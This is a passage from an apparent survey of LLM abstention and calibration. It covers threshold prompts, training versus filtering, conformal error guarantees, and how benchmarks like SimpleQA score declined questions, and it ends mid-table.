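An evaluator can also put the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a threshold *t* as the score for abstaining, where a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain".

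That line affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, it raised the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

With the line, abstention was already 93% at a 50% threshold, so it had little room to rise. But abstention also barely changed, by at most 3.4 percentage points, in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Other changes in wording had large effects. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Permission to abstain with no stated threshold produced a rate of 55%.

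Moon also checked individual questions. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the version, broke this condition across five thresholds. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may itself have changed the model's beliefs, so the share is not a pure failure rate.

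The models may have failed because they did not know their chance of being right, or because they did not apply the threshold. To separate the two explanations, Moon showed each model its own answer to a question and told it the probability that the answer was correct. If that probability is 80%, a model that applies the threshold gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and withholds it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means switching between answering and declining exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some versions gave their own judgment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, so for them the test does not fully separate the two explanations.

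Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

These are small open models. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models abstained more when instructed to use a higher threshold, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

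In *Good Memory Has ECC*, Berman and Deng (2026) ran a similar test on models that process both images and text. The models read a long stream of numbers or watched a video, then answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether a particular sequence or event had occurred in it. One prompt scored a right answer +3 and a wrong one −1, and told the model to answer only if it was more than 25% confident. The other used scores of +1 and −4 and a threshold of 80%.

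A guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, so a model that followed the first prompt would answer every question. Qwen3-Omni answered 39% of the number-stream questions under the first prompt and 47% under the second, even though the second penalized mistakes more heavily. Across all the models and tests, the largest fall in coverage from the first prompt to the second was 6.2 points. The study also counts a reply as an abstention if it lacks a properly formatted answer or was cut off by the length limit, so some abstentions were not decisions to decline.

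Two versions of InternVL3.5 answered all 640 of their questions on synthetic video under both prompts and got 48.6% right. Under the second payoffs, this loses about 1.6 points per question, while declining every question would have lost none.

Berman and Deng also compared each model's accuracy on the questions it still answered under the second prompt with its accuracy on those it stopped answering. For both groups they scored the model's answers under the first prompt, which serve the same purpose as forced answers. The study reports this comparison only for the 21 cases where a model dropped at least five answers, and the kept answers were more accurate in 16 of them. Most models therefore tended to withhold their less accurate answers, but withheld too few.

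On 64-second natural videos, the answers Qwen2.5-VL kept were 56 percentage points more accurate than those it dropped, but it dropped too few. Its coverage fell only from 67.0% to 60.8%, and 73.8% of the answers it gave under the second prompt were right. That is below the 80% threshold, so it still lost about 0.3 points per answer.

Berman and Deng call this property calibration, but they define it by when a model declines, without using any stated confidence. Their results therefore do not show whether the models' confidence would have been accurate.

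### Training the decision or filtering the answers

If instructions don't make a model follow the threshold, developers can train it to decline, or leave it unchanged and filter its answers. Terven and colleagues compared these two approaches with Qwen3-14B. For a threshold *t*, a right answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong answer scored −*t*, and declining scored 0.

The training route used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward responses that earn more reward. Four variants were trained at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested at 65% and 85%. For filtering, the untrained model gave its best answer, and a program released that answer if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the threshold. The estimate came either from the model's own rescaled judgment or from the separately trained judge described in the last section. The table averages points and coverage over the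 two test thresholds and calculates selective risk from the pooled answers.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA points per question | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
| Best variant trained to decline | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
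| Filter, rescaled own judgment | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Filter, trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |
| Decline everything | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the trained judge released 50% more answers than the simpler filter, with a lower error rate. It also scored more points than the filter in all three training runs. The ranking of the reinforcement-learning variants changed from run to run, so the comparison can't show which training choices helped.

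The trained models also responded weakly to the threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% cut the best variant's coverage by only 2 points, while the trained judge's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%. Terven and colleagues point to a possible reason. Training rewards a response according to how much better it scores than other responses to the same question. If none of the responses abstains, a higher threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the differences between them do not change.

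Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, more directly, with examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, coverage fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised coverage at the 75% threshold to 93%.

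A filter outside the model reliably lowers coverage as the threshold rises, because every answer that passes a higher threshold also passes a lower one. In Moon's main test, a filter on rescaled self-judgments answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. But the points still depend on whether the rescaled self-judgments are accurate.

Terven and colleagues fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, where every method lost points. Under their payoffs, points per question equal coverage times accuracy minus the threshold, that is, coverage × (accuracy − threshold), so a method gains points only if the accuracy of its released answers exceeds the threshold. The answers that the trained judge released on NQ-Open were 54.3% accurate at the 65% threshold and 66.2% accurate at the 85% threshold. The judge lost points even though it also ranked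 answers better than the original model on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648.

Some of the shortfall came from grading that marked correct answers wrong. Correcting the reviewed cases raised the judge's result from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero, so there is still no evidence that answering was better than declining everything.

Moon found that the direction of a transfer matters. When a filter rescaled on TriviaQA was applied to PopQA, whose questions are more obscure, coverage was 29% at the 75% threshold and the score was worse than declining every question. A filter rescaled on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious, but at the 50% threshold it clearly beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line. Confidence fitted on easy questions is too high for hard ones, and when the threshold is high, overconfidence lowers the score more than underconfidence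 does.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer can choose the highest acceptable error rate among released answers, say 10%, instead of setting payoffs, and then look for a threshold that meets it. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026; the method is called CIC) do this in nearly the same way. Both need a fixed model, a score for how uncertain each answer is, and a calibration set of separate questions with known answers. The developer also chooses how much risk of exceeding the error limit to accept, for example 5%.

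For each candidate threshold, the method counts the calibration answers that pass and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the method computes an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate will exceed only 5% of the time. With *k* errors among *n* released answers and an accepted risk of *δ*, the simpler version is Hoeffding's bound:

$$\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

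The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter in the examples below. It is the highest true error rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors is at least *δ*. The method then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. The table gives an example with a limit of 10% and *δ* = 5%, using confidence as the score.

| Release answers above | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
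|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 14% | 6% |
| 85% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| 75% | 300 | 27 | 9% | 16% | 12% |

With the Clopper–Pearson bound, the method selects the 85% threshold. The 75% threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below the 10% limit, because 300 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above it. With Hoeffding's bound, no threshold passes, so the system would decline every question. Even with no errors, certifying a 10% limit takes 29 released answers with Clopper–Pearson and 150 with Hoeffding, and certifying a 5% limit takes 59 and 600, respectively.

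Trying many thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that passes increases the chance that the chosen threshold passed by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by dividing *δ* by the number of thresholds, which must be fixed in advance. In the example, this raises the chosen threshold's bound from 8% to 9%, which still passes. COIN avoids the division by testing thresholds from strict to permissive and keeping the last one before the first failure. The published CIC algorithm also omits the division but continues past failures, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

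In Dong and Shinnou's experiments on TriviaQA with a 10% error limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound, seven models had average error rates between 8.6% and 9.2%. These averages fit the guarantee but do not test it directly, because the guarantee is about how often the error rate exceeds the limit. Coverage ranged from 52% to nearly 100%. With a 5% limit, the method found no acceptable threshold for Vicuna-7B in 99 of 100 random splits of the data.

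### What the guarantee leaves open

COIN and CIC limit selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. Other methods limit generalized risk, the chance that any given question produces a wrong released answer. Terven and colleagues distinguish the two when they discuss conformal abstention, which controls generalized risk. Generalized risk equals coverage times selective risk, so a system can lower it just by answering less. At the 85% threshold on NQ-Open, their trained judge released answers to 4.3% of the questions, and 33.8% of those answers were wrong, but the generalized risk was only about 1.5%.

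Neither kind of limit makes the individual confidence numbers accurate. Dong and Shinnou state that the uncertainty score need not be calibrated and only has to rank answers usefully. If the model in the example halved every stated confidence and the developer halved the thresholds, the same 200 answers would pass with the same 8% bound, but the model would be underconfident on them by at least 45 points. The bound also applies to the 200 answers as a whole, so it does not reflect that the 100 answers above 95% confidence contain 2 errors and the next 100 contain 8.

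The guarantee also depends on the calibration questions resembling the questions the system later receives. Suppose that 150 of the 200 released answers in the example are to easy questions, with 3 errors (2%), and 50 are to hard questions, with 7 errors (14%). If hard questions later make up three quarters of the released answers, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 11% and exceeds the limit, although the model and its threshold are unchanged.

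In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a single threshold on multiple-choice questions. When they changed the mix of question groups, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. They instead set a separate threshold for each group, such as hard questions within one subject, and divide *δ* by the number of groups. Their method checks a question against the threshold of its most specific group, then against those of the broader groups that contain it, and the model declines if the question passes none of them.

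On ARC-Challenge, setting a separate threshold for each difficulty group eliminated violations in 500 trials for two of the three models. Without the grouping by difficulty, the violation rate was 11%, the same as with a single threshold. The separate thresholds lowered coverage by 22 to 37 points, partly because having fewer calibration questions in each group loosens the bound. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those two models declined every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

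## How benchmarks score a declined question

An evaluator has to decide how to score the questions that a model or filter declines. The evaluator can leave them out, record a chance-level confidence, mark them wrong with zero confidence, mark them wrong with the model's stated confidence, make the model guess, or award a fixed number of points. This choice can change a calibration score by more than 30 points even when the model's answers stay the same.

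### One model under each treatment

Model A states 90% confidence on all 100 questions. It answers 64 of them and gets 58 right. It would have got 9 of the 36 declined questions right.

| Treatment of the 36 declined questions | Confidence recorded | Marked right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | none | none | 0.6 points | 0.085 |
| Chance-level confidence, random answer | 25% | 9 on average | 0.4 points | 0.122 |
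| Zero confidence, marked wrong | 0% | 0 | 0.4 points | 0.054 |
| Stated confidence, marked wrong | 90% | 0 | 32 points | 0.346 |
| Forced guess | 90% | 9 | 23 points | 0.274 |

The model is almost perfectly calibrated according to three of these ECEs and badly overconfident according to two. Recording the 36 declined questions as wrong answers with zero confidence adds no calibration error, so averaging them in lowers the ECE from 0.6 points on the answered questions to 0.4. Recording them as random answers with chance-level confidence gives the same ECE on a four-option test if exactly 9 of the 36 are right. In any single run, random variation in that number adds about 2 points to the ECE.

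A fixed payoff doesn't measure calibration. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining, model A earns 66.4 points, compared with 34 if it answers everything. It would earn the same 66.4 points if it stated 60% or 99% confidence on every answer, because the payoff depends only on which questions it answers and whether it gets them right. Plain accuracy is also a fixed payoff, with zero for both wrong answers and declining. Model A's accuracy falls from 67% to 58% when it can decline.

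### What each treatment rewards

If a model's stated confidence equals its true chance *p* of being right, its expected Brier loss from answering is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Whether declining lowers its Brier score depends on the loss the evaluator assigns to a declined question.

| Treatment | Loss for declining | Declining lowers the expected Brier score when |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | none, and the question leaves the average | the expected loss from answering is above the average on the other answers |
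| Chance-level confidence, four options | 0.1875 on average | *p* is between 25% and 75% |
| Zero confidence, marked wrong | 0 | *p* is anything except 0% or 100% |
| Stated confidence, marked wrong | *p*² | *p* is below 50% |
| Forced guess | the same as answering | never |

Scoring a declined question as a wrong answer with zero confidence is the easiest treatment to exploit, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect ECE and Brier score. If declined questions were left out instead, both scores would be undefined for that model.

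The chance-level treatment reduces the incentive to decline but doesn't remove it. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.24 if it answers and states 60% confidence, but 0.1875 if it declines, so it can still score better by declining a question it would more likely get right than wrong. The treatment also depends on the number of options. On a free-form question, a random answer is almost never right, so chance-level confidence is close to zero, and the treatment becomes nearly the same as the one a model can exploit by declining everything.

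Keeping the stated confidence and marking the declined question wrong has the opposite effect for confident models. A model that declines a question at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, while answering it would bring an average penalty of 0.09 if the 90% is accurate. An evaluator can do this by accident by asking for a confidence with every reply and using a grader that only marks replies right or wrong.

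Giving each declined question a loss of 0.25 would remove the advantage of declining for any model that states its true chance of being right. An overconfident model would still gain by declining. On its hard questions, model A states 90% but is right a quarter of the time, so its expected loss is 0.61 if it answers and 0.25 if it declines. This incentive to decline seems reasonable, since a reader is better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong answer stated at 90%.

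Forcing a model to guess when it declines avoids rewarding or penalizing declining only if the guess and its confidence match what the model would otherwise have given. The evidence on forced answers showed that they sometimes differ.

### The case for leaving declined questions out

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for scoring calibration on answered questions only. Its Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines how often a model abstains or hedges, how often it avoids stating a falsehood without qualification, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it answers without hedging. The test has 3,000 questions, divided equally among invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, obscure true facts, and documents with the relevant value blacked out.

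After each reply, a separate prompt asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and told the model to report 0 if it had given no factual answer. Across 14 models, the share of abstentions that received a confidence of exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%, with a median of 35.6%. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, eleven models mostly gave 1 when they did not report 0, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly gave values such as 0.95 or 0.98. Şenol and colleagues think that these values express confidence in the decision to abstain, since the model gave no answer.

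ECE compares a confidence with the correctness of an answer, so both have to refer to the same claim. After an abstention, they may refer to different claims. Suppose model A followed the instruction as often as these models did and otherwise reported 100%, while the evaluator marked every declined question wrong. With a separate bin for each stated confidence, its ECE would be about 8 points at the highest rate of compliance and 34 points at the lowest, and the difference would come entirely from how often it followed the instruction. An earlier version of the quotient pooled every reply with a confidence, and the study warns against comparing that version's values with the new ones.

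*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a different pattern. When a prompt asks for a best guess and a confidence together, models that say they don't know almost always report a confidence near zero. The paper cites the original SimpleQA study for this, but that study gives no confidence figures for declined questions. Both findings may be right, because the prompts differ. One asks for the confidence in the same reply as the answer, and the other asks for it afterwards, when "how confident are you?" can easily refer to the abstention.

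The argument about mismatched claims is a good reason not to use the confidence a model reports after "I don't know". It does not rule out using a forced guess with its own confidence, because that confidence refers to an answer. The argument also applies poorly to hedged answers such as "probably 1912". Şenol and colleagues leave these out of the calibration score too, although each contains a claim that its confidence can refer to.

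Şenol and colleagues also argue that counting abstentions in the calibration score would reward the same behaviour twice, because the other two measures already credit it. This argument is sound when the scores are added into a single total, as they are here, but it doesn't apply to a calibration score reported on its own.

Excluding declined questions also makes the calibration scores cover very different shares of the test. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave unhedged answers to about 14% of the questions and GPT-4o mini to about 73%, so Claude's ECE of 42 points is based on roughly 420 answers and GPT-4o mini's ECE of 70 points on almost 2,200. The mix of questions also differs. No substantive answer can be right on invented entities and blacked-out documents, so a model that answers more of those questions has a harder calibration test. Şenol and colleagues report the number of answers behind each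 score and add a check that gives the four groups equal weight.

Users see a confidence only when the model answers, which is also a practical reason to leave declined questions out. For model A, the 0.6-point figure best describes users' experience.

This argument assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the test. Model A answers all the easy questions and a tenth of the hard ones. If 80 of every 100 questions were hard instead of 40, it would answer 28 and get 21 right. It would state 90% confidence in those answers but be right 75% of the time, making it 15 points overconfident on the answers users see. The argument also assumes that the model keeps declining the same questions. A user who replies "just give me your best guess" gets an answer that was not counted in the score, and a developer who rewrites the prompt may change coverage by tens of points.

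### The case against leaving them out

ConfidenceBench treats each refusal on its four-option questions as a random answer given with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues decided against excluding refusals because that would favor models that refuse most often on difficult questions, as it does model A.

On multiple-choice tests, some models express ignorance by refusing, while others choose an option and state 25% confidence. In ConfidenceBench, the Claude and Gemini 3.x models almost never refused and instead lowered their confidence. Scoring refusals at 25% confidence also makes them count the same as these guesses. Excluding refusals would drop the questions one model refused but keep another model's low-confidence guesses.

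Excluding refusals can also make a model look worse, as it did for GPT-5 mini in *I-CALM*. The effect on ConfidenceBench's results seems small. Each of its 15 models received 200 questions three times. The table shows the models with the most refusals, counting any reply without a readable choice of option as a refusal. The last column estimates the Brier score without refusals by removing the expected loss of 0.1875 for each one.

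| Model | Refusals out of 600 | Published Brier score | Estimate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 112 | 0.133 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73 | 0.131 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 0.227 | 0.230 |

Excluding refusals would improve GPT-5 Nano's score by about 0.012, less than the standard deviation of 0.021 between its three runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers score worse on average than a random guess at 25%, so scoring each refusal as such a guess slightly improves its result. The rule is meant to keep refusals from making a model look better than it is, but it can have that effect when the model is badly calibrated.

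Using 25% also assumes that the model would not have known the answer, which is doubtful for the many refusals that concerned copyright. On ConfidenceBench's "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain date, the better models stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. If the same is true of refused questions, scoring a refusal as a random answer understates how well the model would have done if forced to guess.

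### Confidence in the refusal itself

Some benchmarks treat declining as a response that can be right or wrong. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave models a question and a passage to answer it from, after altering the question or passage to create a flaw such as a contradiction or a missing fact. Mild flaws left the question answerable, but for more serious ones the correct response was to refuse and give a code for the reason. These refusals were for inadequate information, not policy.

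The calibration test prompted models to give one of five confidence levels with every answer or refusal. ECE ranged from 22.6 to 51.9 points on refusals and from 40.6 to 58.0 points on answers, so Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models are better calibrated when they refuse.

That result can't be compared with calibration on forced guesses, because the model is reporting confidence in its refusal rather than in an answer. The prompt defined the top confidence level as being 90% to 100% sure "about your response", and for a refusal the response is the refusal code. A model that is 95% confident in a refusal may be almost certain that the passage lacks the answer. A refusal counts as correct only if its code matches the flaw. GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the questions it should have refused, but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of its refusals. Its confidence might refer to the decision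 to refuse, the reason, or both.

The difference in ECE between refusals and answers may also have little to do with confidence. Depending on the model, 73% to 99% of all replies were given at the top confidence level, which was scored as 95%. When nearly every reply has that confidence, ECE is close to 95% minus accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right 40.6% of the time at the top level, a gap of 54.4 points, and its overall ECE was 54.6. If models state the top level as often on refusals as overall, refusals have a lower ECE mostly because graders marked more of them correct.

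The same idea works for questions that a model declines because it doesn't know the answer, if the evaluator has also forced it to guess. Declining then counts as right when the guess is wrong. Model A declined 36 questions and 27 of its forced guesses were wrong, so declining was right 75% of the time. If it had stated 90% confidence in each decision to decline, it would have been 15 points overconfident. Pooling these decisions with its answers would give 85 right out of 100 and a calibration gap of 5 points. Because that gap covers both answers and decisions to decline, presenting it as the calibration of the model's answers alone would be misleading.

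### How SimpleQA scores accuracy

Benchmarks that developers use to compare models have more developed rules for accuracy than for calibration. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. An automatic grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The study reports the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and their harmonic mean, the F-score. With *C* right and *E* wrong answers out of *N* questions,

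$$F = \frac{2C}{C+E+N}$$

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score rewards guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure. In fact, the incentive is stronger. Attempting one more question with a chance *p* of being right raises the expected score if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+E+N} = \frac{F}{2}$$

GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have raised its score by guessing on any declined question where its chance of being right was above 19%. The threshold falls with the score, so the weakest models have the most reason to guess. Model A would get only a quarter of the hard questions right, which is below its threshold of about 35%, so its F-score is higher when it declines them (70.7%) than when it answers everything (67%).

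Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, zero for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 9 points, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of the questions it attempts right, and none of the models they tested came close to that.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, corrected some of the answers and kept the three grades and the F-score. They also had a set of replies graded ten times each and examined the replies whose grades varied most. Some of the variation was over whether a reply counted as an attempt, for instance when a model said that the information didn't exist.

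The new grading instructions treat some hedges differently. The original prompt lists a reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters as incorrect. The new prompt lists almost the same reply as not attempted, because it does not settle on one candidate. For a model that often replies this way, the new instructions raise selective accuracy and lower coverage, even though the model has not changed. A calibration score that left out non-attempts would also exclude these replies.

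The share of SimpleQA Verified questions that models attempted ranged from 33.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 99.3% for GPT-4.1 and o3. Models can have similar F-scores even when their attempt rates differ this much.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 35.5% | 96.9% |
| Right | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Wrong | 16.3% | 69.1% |
| F-score | 28.3% | 28.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, −1 for a wrong answer | +2.9 | −41.3 |

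Gemini 2.5 Flash gave four times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4, but their F-scores are practically the same.

### SimpleQA with a price on errors

Ravikumar re-scored the original SimpleQA results with fixed payoffs. A right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing. A wrong answer loses one point in the first points column and two in the second, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 67%. Every model dates from 2024, so the table illustrates the scoring rule but provides little evidence about current models.

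| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Points at −1 | Points at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 29.3% | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6% | −81.9 | −172.4 |
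| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4% | −55.3 | −118.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 9.2% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | n/a | 0 | 0 |

The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-4o ranks second on the F-score but sixth when the penalty is one point. When the penalty is two points, the top two models are the ones that declined three quarters of the questions, including Claude 3 Haiku, which moves from last on the F-score to second.

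Declining every question scores zero, which beats every model under both penalties for a wrong answer, because even the highest accuracy on attempted questions, o1-preview's 47.0%, is below the lower threshold. Declining everything is the right policy under this scoring, but a score of zero gives no information about what a model knows.

Ravikumar adds that "not attempted" is a label the grader assigns to free-text responses, since the models had no separate option for declining. The SimpleQA prompt also did not include these payoffs. The table therefore shows how well each model's default behavior suits a given penalty for wrong answers, and a model that knew the penalty might have answered a different set of questions.

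Other benchmarks now account for declined questions, either in their scoring or by reporting how often models decline. Ravikumar reports that AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across subjects, deducts one point for a wrong answer, and that only three of 36 models scored above zero. He also notes that the FACTS leaderboard publishes a hedging rate beside accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes its closed-book questions as covering facts that interest many users, do not change over time and appear in Wikipedia. A model has probably seen such facts in training, so a declined question is more likely to indicate a failure of recall than an unanswerable question.

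By contrast, Ravikumar points out that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four tests that he considers dominant in model rankings, give no credit for declining. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice, so even a blind guess scores higher on average than declining.

### How the same benchmarks score calibration

SimpleQA's calibration results come from a different prompt than its accuracy results. To measure calibration, Wei and colleagues asked each model for its "best guess" and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The prompt doesn't offer the option to decline, so this resembles the separate run an evaluator would use to get answers to declined questions. The researchers sorted the replies into 15 confidence bins and plotted accuracy against stated confidence. All the models were overconfident, but o1-preview and GPT-4o were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

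Readers therefore can't tell from the "not attempted" figures in the accuracy table how many questions the calibration plot covers. A model can still write "I don't know" as its best guess, and the paper doesn't explain how such a reply enters the plot. If the evaluator counts the reply as not correct and the model gives a confidence near zero, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* describes, it becomes a nearly perfect prediction in the lowest bin. If the evaluator drops the reply, the curve covers only the questions the model answered.

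Wei and colleagues also measured calibration without asking the model to state its confidence. They asked it each question 100 times and compared the frequency of its most common answer with that answer's accuracy. The paper does not give a rule for counting declined attempts here either. A model that replies "I don't know" 60 times and names the same city 40 times could count as 60% confident in a non-answer, 40% confident in the city, or, if the evaluator drops the non-answers, 100% confident in the city.

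SimpleQA Verified does not report a calibration score, so anyone who computes one from its replies has to choose how to treat declined questions. For models that decline often, that choice would largely determine the result. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right. The benchmark did not ask for confidence, but suppose the model had stated 80% on every question, including those it declined. Its ECE would be 26 points with the declined questions left out, 9 points with them recorded at zero confidence and marked wrong, and 61 points with them kept at 80% and marked wrong.

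## Reporting calibration when a model can decline

Each of the three ECEs at the end of the last section is usable only if the reader knows which questions it covers and how the evaluator treated the rest. A calibration report therefore needs several figures side by side, and comparing models requires further checks.

### What to report

A report should begin with the question set, the model version and the exact prompt, including whether the prompt offered a way to decline. Wording can change coverage by tens of points, as Moon's added line did. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found the same when they asked language models to infer people's race or ethnicity from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 53.8% of people from their full names, but only 31.1% when it also saw their county, which should have made the task easier. One wording of the request drew a refusal for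 99% of names. Other details matter less. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that moving the "Unknown" option among three positions changed abstention rates only modestly, and that changing the sampling randomness had no significant effect.

Ravikumar adds a reason to tell every model how to decline. Developers of proprietary models can train them to decline with a set reply, while evaluators usually test open models with a fixed prompt. A benchmark that counts only that set reply as declining will favour the proprietary models unless its prompt specifies the reply.

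Coverage is most useful when reported as three counts, such as "58 right, 6 wrong, 36 declined". From these, a reader can calculate accuracy, selective risk and the score under any choice of points for each outcome.

The report should then say what the evaluator counted as declining, and count plain "I don't know" replies, policy refusals, hedged answers and unreadable output separately. In Pipal and colleagues' main test, Haiku left about half of the people without a label. It explicitly refused for 21% of people and answered "Unknown" for 29%. A single count of non-answers would have hidden that, among Black voters, those who got "Unknown" answers were older on average (55.0, against 50.1 for all Black voters) and those who got explicit refusals were younger.

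Technical failures can matter as much. Şenol and colleagues left one model out of their main analysis because its provider cut off so many replies that they could not determine its score. Reporting how reliably the grader recognises a non-answer also helps. Moon had a second automatic grader re-mark about 3,300 replies. The two graders agreed on which replies were abstentions with a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A simple rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence reached 0.86.

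The report should give accuracy, average stated confidence, the calibration gap, the ECE and the Brier score for the answered subset. These figures describe what users see. The report should also give the number of answers at each confidence level, since a level with only six answers gives very little evidence about calibration.

Evaluators should then report the same figures for the full question set, using forced answers for the declined questions. These figures describe how well the model's confidence would match its accuracy if it had to answer every question. Evaluators should state whether the forced answers came from the same reply as the "I don't know" or from a separate run, because the two can differ. An evaluator who has neither can publish the bounds instead. Evaluators who scored declined questions another way, such as by assigning them all zero confidence, should state the method.

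The report also needs a discrimination measure, such as AUROC. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, as it often is on the questions a model answers.

None of these figures measures how well the model chose what to decline. Measuring that requires the error capture rate and correct-answer retention, both of which use the forced answers. Their combination, *J*, is not enough by itself, because models suited to different uses can have the same *J*. A model that declines half its wrong answers and none of its right ones, which would suit a trivia app better, has a *J* of 0.5. So does a model that declines all its wrong answers and half its right ones, which might suit a hospital.

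Finally, each figure needs a confidence interval. The evaluator can get one by resampling the test questions with replacement many times and recalculating the figures each time. Each sample should be drawn from the full question set, because a different sample of questions would change the number of answers as well as their accuracy.

### Comparing models that answer different questions

Two common methods are meant to make the comparison between models fair. Pipal and colleagues used both to compare Haiku with pyethnicity on 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race or ethnicity. Pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter records, and it labels everyone. The study measures accuracy rather than calibration, and many of Haiku's missing labels were refusals, but the selection problem is the same.

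| Voters used for the comparison | Haiku accuracy | pyethnicity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All voters each tool labelled (50.5% for Haiku, 100% for pyethnicity) | 89.3% | 78.5% |
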